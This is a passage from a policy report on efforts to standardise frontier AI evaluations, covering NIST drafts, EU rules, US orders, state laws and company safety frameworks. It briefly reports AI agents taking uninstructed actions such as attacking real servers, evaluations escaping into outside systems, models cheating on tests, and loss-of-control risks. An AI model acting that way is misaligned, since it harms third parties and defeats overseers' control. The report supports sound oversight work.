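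The second request applies just as much to early warning. An organisation could follow all three parts of the draft, find a dangerous ability and still have no plan for responding to it. NIST could reasonably answer that it should not dictate company decisions in a guide to measurement, but it could at least recommend that evaluators record who will receive the result and what that person can do about it.

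NFHA also ran into a problem that could affect any test scored by another AI model. The company that provides the judge model can withdraw it, which breaks the test. If the developer in the break-in case had to replace its judge between two quarterly tests, a higher score might result from the new judge's more lenient scoring. The developer would need to keep the old answers and rescore them with the new judge before comparing the two results. NFHA's test also needed human checks, because automated scoring missed made-up content and faults in the prompts.

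NIST does not appear to have published a final version by December 2026, but the International Network built its July guidance on the draft. NIST did not plan to publish the comments on the draft, so readers of a final version may struggle to tell which criticisms NIST rejected, except where commenters published their own letters.

If task length doubles every four months, it grows almost sixfold in ten months, more than the margin of 4.8 that the developer set in the break-in case. General advice such as "define the objective first" does not go out of date that quickly, but a recommended token budget or a list of suitable benchmarks might.

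### Further guidance on incidents, uplift and dual-use chemistry

NIST's later documents use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order told federal agencies to make this change in official communications. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In these documents, "SI" therefore covers ordinary AI systems and does not imply that a system is more intelligent than people.

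On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or controls. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

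In the usual legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. A control incident is instead defined by its source, the AI system. For example, a control incident occurs if a developer tells its model to break into a practice network and the model attacks a real company's server instead. If an attacker had hidden an instruction in the model's input telling it to attack the server, the agencies would regard the action as instructed and would not count it as the primary cause of a control incident.

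The two problems have different remedies, but evaluators may have trouble telling them apart in the first hours, when they don't yet know why the agent acted. They would be wise to stop the run in either case and classify the problem later.

The agencies recommend giving agents the least access they need, using each test computer only once, and sending all network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations. Evaluators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, assess the risks before a run starts, and confirm that they have contained any incident before agents resume work. These steps might have prevented some of the incidents of 2026, in which evaluations reached outside systems. A developer that can test without accidents is also less likely to have to halt its tests and lose warning time, though these steps do not help it measure dangerous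 abilities.

A month later, on 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft of SP 2400-801, which covers human uplift studies, with comments open until 22 February 2027. NIST had promised in January to write guidance on more kinds of evaluation. The uplift guidance should be particularly useful for biological risks.

NIST's centre also helps to create tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI. The answers could have harmless or harmful uses, such as a synthesis that could yield a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered a question even when they identified that it might have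 a harmful use.

Those scores leave room to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Scale kept the questions private to reduce the risk that models had trained on them. A shared test like this lets a government measure every model the same way, but it would still need an uplift study to work out which score should worry it.

NIST has also proposed a more flexible approach in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own assessments. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST took comments on the proposal from 7 August to 6 October. The method suits organisations that use AI for different purposes, such as a hospital and a bank, but two frontier developers could both follow it and produce results that nobody could compare. For early warning, governments need some tests that are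 the same for every company.

### The slower route to a consensus standard

NIST can issue guidance on its own, but a consensus standard needs the agreement of many organisations, often from many countries. This gives the standard more authority but takes longer. NIST is trying to shorten the process by writing a "zero draft", a preliminary text that is as complete as possible before formal negotiations begin. It announced the project in March 2025 and chose AI testing as one of two pilot topics.

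NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes the steps for developing the testing standard. NIST collects comments on the outline, writes a full text and collects comments again. For the first full text, it considered comments received by 12 September 2025. NIST then submits the result to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If that committee supports the draft, it proposes the draft to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. If the subcommittee accepts the proposal, it follows its usual process, in which NIST has no more influence than any ordinary contributor.

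NIST said it kept the proposal general because "the field is developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization" of specific methods. The proposal mainly aims to settle terms and help organisations choose an approach. Evaluation is the broad term for judging whether something meets a set of criteria. Testing is a form of evaluation that measures a characteristic using a strictly specified procedure that others can repeat. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use.

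In the break-in case, counting 12 solved intrusions is testing, and deciding whether that result meets the safety criteria is part of the evaluation. A standard that required companies to distinguish the two would be useful because developers could no longer present a test score as a judgment about safety. But two companies could still use the same terms for very different tests. NIST also acknowledges that evaluation results hold only for a limited time and that evaluators will often have to rely on probabilities.

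At ISO and IEC, national standards bodies comment and vote on successive drafts. ISO's usual development track allows up to 36 months. SC 42, the two organisations' joint committee on AI, began work in 2017, and its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on how organisations should manage AI, came out in December 2023. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, repeats the agency's finding that relatively few SC 42 projects have dealt with measurement. Lane adds that AI standards will often trail use of the technology, especially for generative AI.

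At a doubling time of four months, task length would grow about 500-fold in 36 months. This is not a forecast, because the trend could slow or break, but it shows why a consensus standard should not fix numbers that depend on models' current abilities, such as a token budget.

Consensus standards can also do harm. Lane points out that governments can use technical standards to keep foreign competitors out of a market. No shared method exists for measuring whether AI standards increase innovation or trust, so supporters have little evidence of how much good the standards do. Lane proposes comparing organisations affected by a standard with similar unaffected ones, but this will be difficult for frontier AI, which has few developers.

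Europe has a similar process with a closer link to law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, such as letting some drafts skip the final vote. They aimed to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. The first of these drafts, on quality management, went out for public enquiry on 30 October 2025.

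Once the Commission has officially listed one of these standards, a company that follows it can be legally presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. Companies therefore have a strong reason to use a standard that is nominally voluntary. However, the Commission's request covered high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. For frontier models, the EU relies on a code of practice instead.

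### From joint tests to shared guidance

Governments can also coordinate by running the same tests. In November 2024, several governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members ran three joint testing exercises between late 2024 and July 2025.

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, making up information, and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. The second exercise tested two models for harmful answers in ten languages. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and automated judges still needed human checks. The third dealt with agents that might leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry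 out cyberattacks. The participants found that they had to read what an agent did at each step, because the outcome might not show how the agent reached it.

These exercises were useful mainly for teaching the institutes about testing. None could have given early warning of a dangerous ability in the leading models, because the institutes used models that were already public. But if national institutes get different scores for the same model because they format the questions differently, their governments could draw different conclusions about the same danger.

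In December 2025, CAISI hosted network members, companies and technical organisations in San Diego to identify best practices for automated tests. Two months later, NIST (2026) reported that a preliminary consensus had emerged and that it reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including the draft of AI 800-2. NIST also said it would continue to promote American interests in the network.

The network published its best-practice document in July 2026 for third-party evaluators, particularly new ones, that use existing tests. The document is closely related to NIST's draft, so an evaluator that follows one will satisfy much of the other. But agreement between the two is weak evidence that the advice is right, because any mistake in the NIST draft could have carried over.

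The elicitation protocol is the most detailed part of the guidance, but the network also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write, review and approve an experiment plan and a draft report before they receive the model. In the break-in case, the developer would record its tasks, budget, scoring rule and alert threshold at this stage. If it later wanted to exclude eight runs in which the model had cheated, reviewers could see that this changed the plan.

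Evaluators should also number each version of a test so that readers know when two scores come from different versions. The first digit would change after a significant change in design, such as replacing ten of the fifty intrusions, and the last digit after a bug fix. Even a small correction can change a score greatly, as the scoring fault in CVE-Bench showed, so a developer should rerun older models after any correction that affects scoring, even if only the last digit changes.

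The network warns that deciding to mark answers automatically can influence what evaluators choose to measure. Tests that software can score are cheap and easy to repeat, so evaluators may choose them over tests of the ability they care about.

The network's document does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of safeguards, agents and a model's tendencies, as well as human uplift studies and expert judgements of whether a model can do specialist work. For some of these topics, the network refers readers to other work, including METR's example protocol for agents and RAND's suggestions for uplift studies.

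Two of these omissions affect the break-in case. The guidance applies only in part to the fifty intrusions because they are an agent test, and deciding whether 14 solved tasks should raise the alert requires guidance on interpretation, which it omits. The network had good reasons to start with automated question-and-answer tests, which are the easiest to share and often the first that a new evaluator runs. But the document mostly leaves out the tests that come closest to measuring a serious danger, so government institutes that follow it could still disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

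The guidance also does not specify which steps an evaluator with little money should take first, or whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. Small organisations need that advice most. For early warning, it would be sensible to check for refusals and broken tasks first, because reading a few failed runs takes little work and can reveal a false negative.

### The European Union's code and its enforcement

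The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It does not specify the tests, so independent experts drafted a more detailed code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply, but those that don't sign must show it another way.

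Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In the break-in case, the developer could show internal validity by proving that each intrusion can be solved and that the scoring software can't be fooled. For external validity, it would have to explain how its practice networks resemble those of real companies, including whether anyone defends them. For reproducibility, it would keep the evaluation code, model version and settings another team would need to get consistent results.

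The requirements that a test be realistic and reproducible can conflict. A sealed practice network behaves the same way every time, so results are easy to reproduce, but it lacks the staff who may notice and respond to an intruder at a real company. Adding human defenders would make the test more realistic but its results more variable. The developer could use the sealed network for regular tests and run a smaller number of exercises with defenders to learn how well the scores hold up when people are defending the network.

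Appendix 3 also requires elicitation that is at least state of the art, to reduce the risk of understating what a model can do or being deceived by it. The requirement can therefore become stricter as methods improve, without changes to the code. After AISI published its results with 50 million tokens, a company would have found it hard to defend a cap of 2.5 million for a test of maximum cyber ability. But companies and regulators can disagree about what the state of the art is, particularly when the best methods are unpublished.

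Companies that sign also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. They do not need them if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and found no one qualified. The second exception is realistic because there are few evaluators, but companies could come to use it as a common excuse. A regulator could ask for evidence of whom the company approached, when, and on what terms.

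Under the code, each company defines its own risk levels, so two companies could run equally rigorous tests, get the same score and reach different decisions. This was probably necessary to get agreement in 2025, when experts did not know which scores corresponded to real danger. But compliance with the code therefore does not give governments a common threshold for warning.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

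The Commission's power to evaluate a model especially matters for early warning because it does not have to rely on the company's own score. If the developer in the break-in case reported 12 solved intrusions with a low token budget, the Commission could have experts repeat the test with a higher one. It would still need enough skilled people to do this quickly, because a careful investigation that finds a dangerous ability a year after release may justify a fine but comes too late to serve as an early warning.

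### Classified testing under Executive Order 14409

The United States has taken a more secretive approach to cyber abilities. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, directs a small group of national security officials to develop classified benchmarks. Models that meet a classified threshold become "covered frontier models". The government asks developers that volunteer to take part to give it access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

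On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the framework's text, its measures or when companies would begin to use it.

The American limit of 30 days is close to the EU code's 20 business days for most outside evaluations, but it is a maximum for the government, while the EU figure is a minimum for the evaluators. An agency that receives a model for only five days would still be within the American limit. The 30 days begin only after someone has identified the model as covered, so the government needs earlier evidence of what the model can do, perhaps from the developer's own tests.

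The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. Without an outside check, mistakes in the benchmark could go unnoticed. The federation also criticises the lack of published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since outsiders can't tell whether the government chose firms fairly.

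There are reasonable arguments for keeping the tests secret. Publication carries the usual risks of helping attackers and contaminating training data, and it might also reveal to foreign governments which abilities American officials consider most dangerous. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it to avoid extra scrutiny.

These arguments support hiding the tasks and perhaps the threshold, but not leaving the tests unchecked. Errors are more likely to remain in secret tests, as they did in FrontierMath's unpublished problems. If many of the classified tasks were impossible to solve, a dangerous model might score too low to count as a covered model, and nobody outside the agencies would know.

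The federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres to assess the standards. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE, which already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

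This would keep the tests classified and let qualified people look for mistakes. It would take some extra time and money, although the federation considers this manageable. The centres would be independent of AI companies but less independent of the government, which funds them. An assessor may hesitate to criticise an agency that awards its contracts, so the centres should at least be able to record disagreements and send them to someone outside the NSA, such as the relevant committees of Congress.

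The order's classified benchmarks also cover only cyber abilities, so a model would not count as a covered model just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Because the arrangement is voluntary, a developer that expects an unwelcome result can decline to take part.

### Duties under state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess whether a model has reached them, and use outside evaluators. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This casualty threshold is far below the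 tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind when writing about extreme risks.

Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer also has to publish a summary of its assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These internal-use summaries are valuable for early warning because some dangers, such as a model escaping the developer's control, can arise before release.

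The law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, but it does not require an outside audit or a particular test. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the developer in the break-in case publishes that 14 solved intrusions raise the alert and then ignores a score of 16, it may have broken the law. If it had promised only to "consider" worrying results, the attorney general would have a much weaker case. Companies therefore have a legal reason to keep their published thresholds vague, unless a regulator or a shared standard sets a minimum level of detail.

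New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large developers to publish a similar framework from 1 January 2027 and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

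## How developers adopt shared evaluation rules

California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework but let the developers decide most of what it contains. The frameworks use many of the same terms, but one company could treat a model as dangerous while another considered it acceptable.

### What the company frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* each set out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

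| Company and version | Main risk areas | When it tests | What follows from a worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement | Before it releases a frontier model, and after unexpected jumps in ability | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by models, automated research | A risk report every three to six months, with more for much stronger models | The company explains why it considers the risk acceptable, and delays only in limited cases |
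| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research, loss of control | Before a first release, and after gains that undermine the earlier safety case | At an alert, a response plan; at a critical level, release only if the company judges the risk acceptable |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyber, chemical and biological weapons | During development and before release | At High, no release until the risk falls; at Critical, development stops |
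| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | Before release | The released model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests |

The developer in the break-in case would find a cyber threshold in some of these documents but not in Anthropic's February policy, although Anthropic tests its models' cyber abilities. The companies also have different duties after an alert. Google DeepMind consults experts and draws up a response plan. After a high score on an automated test, an internal safety group at OpenAI decides whether the model has reached the High level or needs deeper tests. An alert alone does not require either company to stop training.

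Developers use similar words for thresholds that differ in substance, most clearly for biological weapons. OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold concerns people with a similar background but covers deploying a weapon as well as creating or obtaining one. Google DeepMind asks whether people with low to medium resources would cause more harm on a severe scale with the model's help. Meta's Critical level applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. xAI limits how often the released model complies with requests, so its threshold depends on safeguards as well as ability.

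Suppose a new model can guide a biology student through growing a known virus, but refuses 97% of such requests. A rival's model already gives the same help. OpenAI would probably classify the new model as High, because no tool in 2021 gave that help. Meta could decide it is not Critical, because the rival's model enables the same attack. The model would meet xAI's limit, because it answers only 3% of these requests. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have to judge whether the student could go on to use the virus, or how much harm would result.

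Meta's wording could also weaken over time, because once one company releases a model that enables an attack, no later model uniquely enables it. OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2021 avoids this problem, though it becomes harder to apply as people forget what they could do without AI.

### How competition changed Anthropic's pledge

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

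Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One reason it gave was that if a careful developer stopped building models while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would be less able to do useful safety research. Anthropic had also found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It added that governments had been slow to act and that some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against a determined state, might be beyond any one company.

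The first reason is serious, but every developer can use it. If developers pause only when they are well ahead, nobody pauses in a close race, which is also when a common rule would help most. A company that leads by one month but needs two months to put safeguards in place would expect to lose first place by waiting, so it would carry on.

OpenAI made its promises depend on what its rivals did before Anthropic did the same. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

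Voluntary pauses continued after the pledge was dropped. Both companies halted some work later in 2026, mostly after their models had acted outside their tests. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies cited these decisions on 30 November when they renewed their calls for tighter rules. The pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes accept a disadvantage without being forced to. But the companies made these decisions at the time, and governments can't plan around a pause that a company might not choose.

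### What a company gains and loses

OpenAI openly makes the commercial case for common rules. In a blog post around the start of December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they argued common standards would keep developers that prioritise safety from falling behind. They acknowledged that OpenAI's September pause had hurt it competitively.

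As a rough estimate, if the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a developer that waits two months alone falls behind by a factor of 2^(2/4), or about 1.4. Under a common threshold, its rivals would also have to wait when their models reached the same level. The leader would still be delayed longer, because it has to develop the safeguards first, and the others might be able to copy them and wait less.

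A shared rule also has benefits that don't depend on what rivals do. Customers and governments may trust a company more if it meets a rule that others recognise. Following a recognised standard may help a company persuade a court that it took reasonable care, although the court can still decide the whole industry was careless. Running one agreed set of tests would also be cheaper than running a different set for each customer, country and auditor.

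Liability can also discourage adoption, because an injured person's lawyers can compare the company's conduct with a precise threshold. Direct cost and delay are deterrents too. An outside review that costs $1 million is a small expense for OpenAI but could be a large one for a new competitor, so the biggest companies may find strict rules easier to accept.

Trade secrets make companies reluctant to share the details that would let others compare results. The Frontier Model Forum notes that full replication of a developer's tests may be impossible if it would reveal sensitive techniques or require infrastructure that the company can't safely share. OpenAI nonetheless published its progress on perplexity, a measure it considers competitively sensitive and describes as its closest approximation of a model's IQ. It suggested using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set shared capability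 thresholds.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next, and the text has N tokens, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower values are better. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because their models split text into tokens differently. If two models assign the same probability, e⁻⁵⁰⁰, to a whole passage, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are about 7.4 and 12.2. A common standard would need to calculate the score per character and use a text that no model had seen in training. Even then, perplexity would measure general ability, and developers would still need separate tests to find which dangers came with it.

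Antitrust law is a further deterrent. Competitors take less legal risk by agreeing on how to measure an ability than by agreeing on when to release products, because agreeing on release dates restricts supply. Standards can also shut out rivals. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court upheld a judgment against a maker of steel conduit for electrical wiring. The company and its allies had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a competing plastic product. AI companies that write standards together therefore have a legal reason, as well as a political one, to give smaller developers and outside experts a real vote.

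### What the Frontier Model Forum has agreed

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members have agreed mainly on general good practice. Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which draws on interviews and workshops with members' safety experts, recommends that evaluators:

- involve experts in the relevant danger from design to interpretation
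- test the complete system, with its safeguards, as well as the underlying model
- consider measuring marginal risk, which is the danger a system adds to what people can already do with other tools
- word the same request in several ways
- test ordinary use as well as deliberate misuse
- publish some of the test material and keep the rest hidden.

In the break-in case, the developer would run the fifty intrusions with and without safeguards, vary the instructions, and compare the results with what an untrained person could do with a search engine. This is sensible advice, but the Forum lets each member choose its own tests, thresholds and response.

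Marginal risk in particular depends on what the model is compared with, such as web search in the Forum's example. If a company compared its model with a rival's, it could find that its model added almost nothing, and the rival could later do the same. Both models might then become much more dangerous without either company reporting a large marginal risk. A shared rule would have to set a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does by using 2021.

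The Forum has also described how members use outside assessors to confirm a developer's work. The assessors can repeat tests, review the test design, or check whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. A design review can miss a coding fault that appears only when the test runs, and a check of the evidence relies on documents that may not match how the safeguards work in practice. The Forum calls all of this current and emerging practice among its members, since no prescribed standards exist. It admits that members have different aims and methods and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare.

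According to the Forum, assessors who repeat tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, and a limited check may be enough for a model far below one. This saves money, and it makes sense if the developer in the break-in case reports 13 solved intrusions, one short of an alert. But the developer's own test determines how far below the threshold the model appears to be. If a low token budget cuts the score from 26 to 2, the model gets only a limited check because its score is misleadingly low. Assessors should therefore also repeat a few tests, chosen at random or by someone other than the developer, on models with low scores.

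### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to go further than the Forum. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because the body would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power.

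The companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines them, and can fine or expel them. Its power comes from the law, which requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. An AI company could leave a purely voluntary body if it disliked a ruling.

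The sponsors originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The White House had told them to reach an industry consensus before it became involved, and some company representatives still hoped for a government role later.

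The Authority's name and leadership were still tentative. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays The Information's reporting, gives the fullest public account of its proposed role. The Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, set qualifications for auditors, and write guidelines for reporting safety incidents. It would also define how companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice, which could settle some of the differences between their frameworks.

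The working group disagreed about whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly, and wanted the Authority to run additional evaluations. The Authority could then give every company's model the same intrusions with the same token budget, so governments could compare the scores directly, whereas if it only approved auditors, each might use a different test. But an organisation that tests models with its sponsors' money would need protection from them, such as fees fixed years in advance.

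Some of the people being considered as scientific advisers already have other roles in AI evaluation, including Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Few people without such ties know enough about frontier testing to do the job, so the Authority would need rules on when an adviser must stand aside.

As of early December 2026, the sponsors do not appear to have announced a launch. Public reports also do not explain what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules. Until the sponsors publish membership terms and penalties, other developers and governments should treat the Authority as a plan.

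### The White House Accord

The government did agree to a looser arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cyber, biology and chemistry, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
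2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company resolves the problems.

This structure could prevent one of the failures in the break-in case, in which an alert reaches people who have no power to delay a release. Under the accord, an outside auditor and board members would receive the result.

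The accord does much less to standardise the evaluation itself. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. None of the four layers includes an alert threshold or requires a company to publish its scores. The auditor checks whether the controls work "as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. For example, a developer that chose a quiz on computer viruses as its test for break-ins could pass the audit by running the quiz properly, even if the quiz was a poor test of that ability.

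The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no penalty for breaking it, so nobody can enforce it as law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". A company that falsely told its customers it had met the accord might face a claim for deception, but the claim would concern the false statement and would not require an audit. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If a company included the four layers in the framework it publishes under California law, the state could hold the company to them.

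On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and each will "aim to" have its board committee review compliance.

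These dates make the accord easier to judge, since outsiders can at least ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, and those standards are internal to each company. In the first audits, six different auditors could therefore each check one company against a different set of rules. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They could use those meetings to agree on a common minimum, such as a token budget for cyber tests and a rule for counting runs in which the model cheated.

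### Who should write the tests

The case for letting companies lead in setting evaluation rules is mostly practical. They have the newest models, the computing power, and many of the people who know how to draw out a model's full ability. They can also change a rule quickly when it stops working, while an international standard can take three years. A rule that engineers from several companies have tried is more likely to work than one drafted by people who have never run an evaluation.

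The objection is that companies would be writing tests that their own products have to pass. They could cause harm without cheating, by choosing tasks that are cheap to score, setting thresholds just above their next model's expected score, or approving auditors who have been easy to work with. Each choice could look reasonable at the time, but together they could make an alert much less likely. Stan reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI.

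Smaller companies have a different complaint. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere has a commercial interest in this argument, but its later conduct supports his claim to accept guardrails. In November, it joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and six other companies, along with Canada and five other countries, in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories agreed to follow common technical standards, and that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing and provide early warnings.

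Developers can truthfully say they support common standards while committing themselves to quite different things. Only OpenAI and Anthropic support all three of the planned Authority, the Paris call and the White House Accord. Google supports the Authority but had not signed the Paris call. Meta has signed the Accord but had not signed the Paris call and is not among the Authority's reported sponsors. The American and Chinese governments had not signed the Paris call either, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce it.

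Companies can contribute what they know to a standard without controlling every part of it. They could propose tasks, token budgets and elicitation methods, and publish their reasons. People with no stake in a release date should set the alert threshold and assign the auditors. In the break-in case, the developer's engineers might explain why a practice network is realistic, while an independent panel decides whether 14 solved intrusions or 20 should raise the alert. The panel would need to see the results of earlier models but not the score of the one awaiting release, so that nobody could move the threshold to suit that model.

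## How a low chance of standardisation affects risk detection

An independent panel could set one industry-wide alert threshold only if every developer accepted its decisions, and no voluntary arrangement so far has included every developer. The harm to early warning depends on which parts of a standard are missing, and developers are much more likely to agree on some parts than on others.

### How likely common standards are

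Forecasters do not appear to have published odds of standardisation. The expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* considered when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model, which is a different question. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 about 98 statements, including some on harmonising thresholds internationally and standardising how to verify them. The experts said what they thought should happen, which is weak evidence of what will happen.

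Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues generally wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, and most thought a company should disclose when its model crosses one. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold, how many there should be, or what else a company should do after its model crosses one, which suggests that agreement on these points will be hard. Schuett and colleagues caution that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because they never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool.

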